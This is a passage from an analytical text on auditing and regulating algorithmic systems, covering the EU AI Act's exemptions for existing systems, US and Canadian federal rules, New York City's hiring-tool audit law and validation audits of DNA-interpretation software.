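Yet Smart Check also shows why early assessment alone is not enough. It passed its bias tests and won expert approval, but still failed with live applications. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. An organisation that treats approval before launch as final will miss problems the tests did not predict.

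Assessing a system before launch is better for finding errors in formulas, unsuitable inputs and objectionable purposes, and for stopping a project at low cost. It cannot replace an audit of the system in use, but it can make that audit far more informative, because the organisation can still measure how its staff decide without the system, arrange to check some cases at random, and choose which outcomes to record for each group. Rotterdam's auditors and the journalists who followed them had to work without most of these preparations.

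## How the law treats new, changed and existing systems

Lawmakers writing rules for machine learning have to decide how to treat systems already in use. They can set a deadline for compliance, or exempt those systems until somebody changes them. The EU has mostly chosen exemption and the US federal government a deadline, while Canada has used both. The choice affects whether organisations repair their older systems or leave them alone.

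### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern high-risk systems. Some of these systems are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include scoring exams, judging loan applications and recruiting staff. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a recruitment tool.

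Suppose a company plans to launch a tool for ranking job applicants in 2028, after the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. It must first carry out its own conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only to Annex III systems that use biometrics, such as remote face recognition. Even a biometrics provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Products follow their own laws, some of which require an outside body.

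Nobody independent takes part in the hiring tool's conformity assessment, so it is not an audit as Birhane and colleagues use the word. The company signs a declaration that the tool conforms, adds the CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and puts it on sale.

After launch, the company must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence of how the tool performs. It needs a written plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027. The amendment dropped an earlier provision for a binding template so that companies could tailor their monitoring, but this will make their plans harder for auditors to compare.

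As deployers, employers who use the tool must assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short compared with the five years of records used in the Barcelona study.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use data that privacy law restricts, such as applicants' race or health, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers. They may use such data only when other data would not be enough, and they must not give other parties access to it. An employer could now run a bias test whose legal basis was previously doubtful, but the access condition may prevent it from sharing the data with an outside auditor.

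If the tool causes a serious incident, the company must report it to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring. The company usually has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and the most widespread harms. Incidents involving a hiring tool are hard to notice because rejected applicants rarely know why they failed, so a company that monitors poorly may not learn of incidents it would have to report.

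National authorities enforce most of these duties and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the company that built the hiring tool also built the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company instead. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order the company to preserve data. A national authority still supervises an unrelated employer that uses the tool, so investigating one unfair rejection could involve two supervisors.

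If the company later makes a substantial modification to the tool, it will need a new conformity assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The company could retrain the tool every year within set accuracy limits without a new assessment if it had described the retraining in the first one. Adding an analysis of applicants' video interviews would probably require a new assessment.

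An employer that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The amendment requires the original company to supply documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This partly addresses the access problem that the Barcelona auditors faced.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The Act's requirements are general. For example, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure for hiring tools. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the matching requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). A company may ignore the standards, but it then has to make its own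 case that its system complies, so for most companies the standards will in practice be the test of compliance.

The standards supporting the AI Act are badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in preparation. Companies can therefore learn how to run their checks, but they don't yet have an agreed way to measure what those checks are supposed to find.

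The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing and partly because many countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the postponement. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but according to the Official Journal, the Parliament voted on its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems.

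| High-risk system | Original start of the rules | New start | If already in use by the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | As above | As above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

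Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo's underlying objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not reduce those demands. The new dates also apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have to prepare without them or press for another postponement.

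### Article 111 and the systems already in use

The exemption in the last column of the table comes from Article 111. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side. Originally, the exemption covered any high-risk system on the market or in use before 2 August 2026. The amended text ties the cut-off to the date the rules begin to apply, which gives providers of Annex III systems 16 more months to launch an exempt system and makers of regulated products two more years. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

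The exemption covers more than systems already in use. According to the amendment's preamble, it applies to a type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before the date may keep selling identical copies afterwards. A hiring tool with a single customer in November 2027 could still be sold to new employers in 2032 without a conformity assessment, while the same tool launched in January 2028 would need one before its first sale.

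This exemption rewards a company for launching early, even if more testing would have improved the tool, and for leaving the design alone afterwards. Suppose that in 2029 an employer finds that an exempt tool favours people who resemble past recruits, because the company trained it to predict whom managers used to hire. The company could tell employers to lower the cut-off score, which probably leaves the design unchanged but also leaves the ranking as biased as before. Training the tool to predict job performance would deal with the cause, as changing the target did for the hospital risk algorithm. But that looks like a significant change of design, which would make the whole Act apply to the tool and so make the better remedy more expensive.

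A company launching a system in 2028 can avoid repeated assessments by describing likely changes in its first one, but the owner of an exempt system can't do this because it has no first assessment. The owner could argue that a repair is not a significant change because it makes the system more compliant, and a regulator might agree. A cautious lawyer would still advise against relying on that argument.

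Nobody can yet measure how strong these incentives are, because the dates have not arrived. They are probably weak for tools built on language models, because companies update these tools so often that a frozen version would soon lose its customers. They are probably stronger for simple scoring models that can run for a decade with little attention. Exempt systems are still subject to data protection and discrimination law, and their makers may face product liability claims. Large employers may also insist on a tool that has passed a conformity assessment, whatever its age.

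In the preamble to the original Act, legislators gave three reasons for the exemption, set out on the European Commission's *Recital 177* page: legal certainty, time for companies to adapt and continuity of service. These are serious reasons. A company that built a tool in 2020 could not have designed it around a law passed in 2024. If its records are gone, as some of Rotterdam's were, assessing the system could mean rebuilding it. Withdrawing a tool overnight also causes problems, as the Dutch benefits office found.

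These reasons justify giving companies time to comply, but not a permanent exemption. The Act gives systems intended for public authorities until August 2030, so the legislators evidently thought that older systems could be brought into line. Recital 177 gives public accountability as the reason for treating public bodies more strictly. That distinction is fair, but a person wrongly rejected by a private employer's tool loses just as much as one wrongly rejected by a public body's. Continuity of service also does not justify selling an old design to new customers, because they do not yet depend on it.

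Even the gain in legal certainty is incomplete. Recital 177 refers to significant changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while Article 111, which is the binding text, mentions only design. If a company began selling an unchanged hiring tool as a way to choose whom to dismiss, it might claim that the tool was still exempt, and a court would have to decide.

### A deadline for US federal agencies

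*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, gave US federal agencies a year to comply with its rules for "new and existing" AI. The memorandum does not cover private companies' systems, although some state laws require audits of those.

The stricter rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer appeals. The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing way of working, a comparison Rotterdam never made. It must also include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and a schedule for reassessment, including after significant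 modifications.

By 3 April 2026 each agency had to document that it was following these practices or safely stop using the system. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but had to recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots were exempt.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor told FedScoop it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements. The State Department retired one use, but its inventory showed no appeal process for the other two.

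NASA also told the reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its published inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring plan as unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency was still operating one high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements, although under the memorandum, agencies had to discontinue such uses. Five departments had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. One was Homeland Security, whose officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database.

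Some agencies exempted systems from the requirements by reclassifying them as not high-impact instead of changing them. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management tool, and the Department of Energy did it with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may have been right, since office software is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But an agency under a deadline has an obvious interest in reading "high-impact" narrowly.

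Later events suggest that classification matters more than the deadline. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. A CV-sorting tool that the EU treats as high-risk could avoid the stricter US rules if a person makes the final choice. The following month, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the internal watchdog of the Small Business Administration, which had listed no high-impact uses in April, called for better classification of such uses.

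Even so, the deadline led agencies to publish previously unpublished details and withdraw some systems, which they would have had no reason to do under an exemption. It is less clear how well the remaining systems work, because the evidence is mainly agencies' own statements. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a noncompliant system cannot use it to make the agency stop.

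### Canada's mixture of exemption and deadlines

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or help to make decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It applies to simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Older systems are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, which is similar to the rule in Article 111.

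The Canadian guide is clearer than the EU law about what counts as a modification. A system comes under the directive if a department upgrades its analytical abilities or uses it for a different service or a different group of people. Security patches don't count, nor does retraining that leaves the system working in much the same way. A department can therefore keep an old model up to date without losing the exemption. But the guide makes no exception for safer designs, so departments still have an incentive to avoid thorough repairs.

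The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanations, and required departments to publish expert reviews before launch. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to comply, and existing systems already under the directive had until 25 April 2024. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* refers to a further deadline in June 2026.

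Departments must publish an impact assessment for each system and update it when the system's functions or scope change. Outsiders can use these assessments to judge compliance, but departments have published them unevenly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article from the directive's early days, cites a newspaper report that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board, the body that issued the directive. More followed, but World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of those published concerned the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others do, or other departments may not have assessed systems they should have. A list of finished assessments cannot show which explanation is right.

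The 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is stronger on access than the US memorandum. It requires departments that license commercial software to keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it where necessary. Its penalties are vaguer. The Treasury Board may take whatever measures it considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law, whereas the US memorandum requires the agency to stop using the system.

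### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes it easier to repair AI medical devices without exempting anyone from the rules. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI devices two years later.

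The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and what results a new version must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might want to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a fresh set of scans, both overall and in every age group. The maker could not use the plan to release a version that finds 93% overall but only 84% in patients over 80. Teaching the program to find tumours as well would need a new application, because that would change what the program is for.

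This arrangement makes planned improvements cheaper than they would be if every important change counted as a new product. It also sets the criterion before anyone sees the results, which makes the later decision easier to audit. The EU's exception for changes foreseen in the first conformity assessment works on the same principle, although for most Annex III systems the company rather than a regulator approves the plan.

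A plan can cover only the changes its maker foresees. It suits drift, because the maker knows in advance that patients and scanners will change. It would not have helped with the hospital risk algorithm, because its developers had not foreseen the fault. For such faults, a regulator could offer a quick review of repairs, during which an older system keeps its legal status. That would remove much of the reason Article 111 creates for leaving a known fault in place.

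## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit of them every year and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Unlike the EU AI Act, the law makes no exception for older systems, so a tool in use for ten years needs a current audit just as a new one does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

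### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. It applies when the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, when a fully remote job is associated with an office there, or when the employment agency is located in the city.

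The audit requirement covers a tool if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and this output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The law protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a particular job. It does not cover searches of a CV bank for possible candidates, so it probably would not apply to a service like the one in Barcelona, where analysts searched among registered job seekers.

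An employer with a covered tool has to take these steps:

1. **Get an audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to build or use it, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
2. **Publish a summary.** The employer posts the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group on its website. The summary must stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
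3. **Notify applicants.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. It must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year.

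Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which answers common questions, explains that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, but the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The vendor that built the tool has no duties under Local Law 144.

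*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) explains that the law relies on publicity instead. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and make informed choices, and pressure on employers' reputations to push vendors towards fairer tools. In Bovens's account of accountability, this makes job applicants the main forum, although almost the only consequence they can impose is not applying.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

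A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio, which the Barcelona audit also used, is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

The four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8, comes from US federal guidelines on hiring. The women's ratio in the example just meets it. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78. Neither a ratio below 0.8 nor one above it proves whether an employer broke discrimination law. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but does not adopt the rule.

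Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate in the formula.

The median is a poor cutoff for auditing tools that employers use to pick a few top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, a disparity the required audit would not show.

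Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, which makes 23 groups. They do not have to look at age or disability. Some of the groups are so small that one person can change the result. The city's rules include a sample audit in which a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they give the group's numbers and explain the omission. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but the smallest groups often get no ratio as a result.

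### What a missing audit means

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 95% broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have used tools they considered outside the law. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Some may never have heard of the law, and some may have commissioned an audit but kept the results private.

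Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, in which outsiders cannot call a missing audit a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applied. Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate how many do not.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. When choosing whom to interview, the first gives the score 40% of the weight and gives experience and education 30% each. The score outweighs every other criterion, so this employer needs an audit. The second gives experience 40% and the score and education 30% each, so it doesn't need one. Applicants cannot see these weights and have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision about whether the law applies.

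Employers also have a reason to decide they are exempt. Wright and colleagues point out that a published audit could expose an employer to a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the fines for not publishing one.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. A search for audits cannot detect this effect, because an employer that has dropped its tool looks the same as one that is ignoring the law.

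### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers and auditors had overwritten earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and type of job. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

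Gerchick and colleagues found that in 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8, because one audit can report many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. If 4% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about 60% of audits covering all 23 groups would contain at least one.

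The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women overall. Some may be due to chance in small groups. But employers with bad results had more reason not to publish them, so the audits do not show how common low ratios are among all hiring tools.

Auditors also used different formulas. The rules require them to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had chosen a different group for comparison.

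The data behind the ratios had more serious problems. The rules call for historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, and 75% of the reports used it. An audit may pool these records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. In the pooled data, the rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, and the first employer could publish the resulting ratio of 0.96 as its own audit result. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.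 Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. The department set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so these audits tend to produce ratios near 1 however the real tool behaves. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

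The law requires employers to publish the date they started using a hiring tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date for 86% of the audits. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. The other employers may have broken the rule on yearly audits or stopped using the tools.

Some companies still made strong claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had passed even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm that reported a failure. These are examples of audit washing. The law has no rules for judging a tool from its audit numbers.

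### How missing data can change a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. The rules require auditors to report how many applicants this affects, but the ratios exclude those applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these people could make. Suppose the auditor knows of *n* applicants from a group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

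s/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women, and the top rate was 0.5. Now suppose there were also 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded:

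| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.8, but the true ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. At the upper end, women would be the most selected group.

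When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and they also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The figure then fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 would be women under this assumption, and the range would narrow to 0.64–1.04.

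The milder assumption may also be wrong. The researchers reviewed studies of how employers collect this information and concluded that missing data was unlikely to follow the same pattern as known data. Both percentages are the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, so neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

Employers should know whether the tool selected applicants whose race or sex is unknown, so auditors could use those results to narrow these ranges. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for these applicants along with the range. The department forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex when it is missing.

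### What the auditors said

Some auditors make such inferences anyway, according to interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted between July and December 2023 with 16 people working under the law. Auditors often used applicants' names to guess their race or sex. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

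Auditors could have difficulty getting any data. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some were reluctant to share them. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also restricted access. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data the audit needed. The same person noted that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the records that made a tool look best. Readers of the published summary would be unlikely to notice.

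The interviewees criticised the definition of a covered tool for creating large loopholes. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Public comments on the draft rules are consistent with this account. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry groups wanted to keep it.

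Most of the auditors supported the aims of the law, and some had seen it do good. One said it had prompted clients to think about how they used AI, and that the audits had given them a single document describing their systems. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. These accounts date from the first months of enforcement, and some come from people who sell services under the law, so they are more useful for identifying problems than for judging how much the law helped applicants.

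### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it received very few. One reason may be that complaints never reached the department, as happened with 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) describes a caller who was told to complain to the employer. The department also asks people for the tool's name and type, which an applicant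 who received no notice is unlikely to know.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department did not follow its own enforcement procedures or consult the city's technology office when making these decisions. It also chose companies that researchers had already listed as publishing audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

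Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools under the law. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But an agency that receives few complaints and reviews only published audits would see little non-compliance even if it were common.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

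The city has since given the department a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. He can also subpoena records, which could show how much weight an employer actually gives to a tool's score. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

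These changes make enforcement more likely, but they don't change the law's definition of a covered tool, its fines or its lack of a pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, has a complaint form but no register of audits.

### What the law achieved

The law led employers to publish some figures about hiring tools that they would otherwise have had little reason to release. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset that other researchers can use to compare tools and years. The law also created work for a new kind of business, and 11 auditing firms appear in that dataset. But Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

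The law's clearest benefit so far may be the evidence it provides for drafting better laws. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. They want each audit to identify the version of the tool, explain where the data came from and measure disparities at the cut-off scores employers actually use. They also call for visible penalties for missing audits. Some of these measures would take little effort, but others, such as agreeing on when a tool should fail an audit, would require lawmakers to settle questions that auditors still dispute.

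A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York City's but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but not to publish the results.

A register of audits would not end null compliance, because an employer that considered itself exempt would have nothing to register. A law could instead require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it does not need one. Employers whose tools really are exempt would have extra paperwork, but investigators would know which employers used such software and could check each explanation against the employer's records.

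## How an audit can meet its standard and still fall short

An audit can follow its rules and still leave out what the people who wrote them wanted to know. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in audits of software that interprets DNA evidence for US criminal courts. The problem in New York City is different, because outsiders there often cannot tell whether an employer has followed the audit law.

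### Software that interprets DNA evidence

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software uses statistical models to assess whether a suspect could be one of them. A laboratory analyst enters the DNA results from the swab and from the suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did instead. A ratio below 1 means the results are more probable if the unknown person contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, announced in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

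A laboratory must run its own tests, called internal validation, before using the software in criminal cases, even though other laboratories may have relied on the product for years. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits under Birhane and colleagues' definition.

The tests should show which kinds of sample the laboratory can interpret reliably, and these findings can determine whether a jury hears the software's results. Federal courts in California and New York have excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own validation. In a 2023 Pennsylvania case, the judge counted a product's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting its results.

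One of those standards is ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board. In the board's standards, "shall" marks a mandatory provision that an assessor can audit.

Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. The researchers listed every "shall" requirement that applied to internal validation and, where the wording was ambiguous, generally chose the reading most generous to the laboratory. For example, they accepted that a laboratory had done "sufficient studies" if it had tested at least two samples that captured one source of variability. On this reading, all five audits could count as compliant.

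They then coded the standard and its factsheet, labelling passages by theme, to work out what the standard was meant to achieve. They sorted these aims into five audit stages taken from Ojewale and colleagues, coded the reports the same way, and went back to the standard to find the wording that had allowed each gap.

### What the five audits left out

The audits fell short at every stage.

| Stage | Aim of the standard | What the reports contained |
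|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst's choices | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors instead of analysts' estimates |
| Criterion | Define acceptable performance in advance | Results described as "high" or "as expected", often with no stated threshold |
| Testing | Cover many types of sample, with enough of each | Accuracy tests only on DNA from one person |
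| Judgement | Decide which results are acceptable and limit use accordingly | Errors described as "not unexpected", and no limits by type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Test samples described vaguely, for instance as "varying" in their amounts of DNA |

The number of contributors matters because analysts often get it wrong. In New York's 2021 audit, they underestimated it for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and in several of these the software's result wrongly favored excluding someone who had contributed. A laboratory that enters the true number tests the software under easier conditions than its analysts will face. Relatives are another common difficulty because they share more DNA than unrelated people do, which makes the software more likely to include the wrong person. Only Colorado and Maryland prepared mixtures specifically to test this.

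The number of test samples also varied widely. For its main tests of error rates, New York used 40 five-person mixtures in 2021 and Maryland used 17 in 2024, and neither explained why its number was enough. If the software makes no errors on 17 mixtures, the true share of such mixtures with an error could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. With 40 mixtures, the upper limit would be 7%.

### From "address" and "consider" to no limits on use

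ASB 018 requires internal validation to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity is the software's ability to support the presence of people who contributed DNA to a sample, and specificity is its ability to support the absence of people who did not. A laboratory can meet this requirement by measuring all four and reporting the figures. The standard defines validation as evidence that a process will meet its "predetermined specifications", but does not require the laboratory to write any specifications down.

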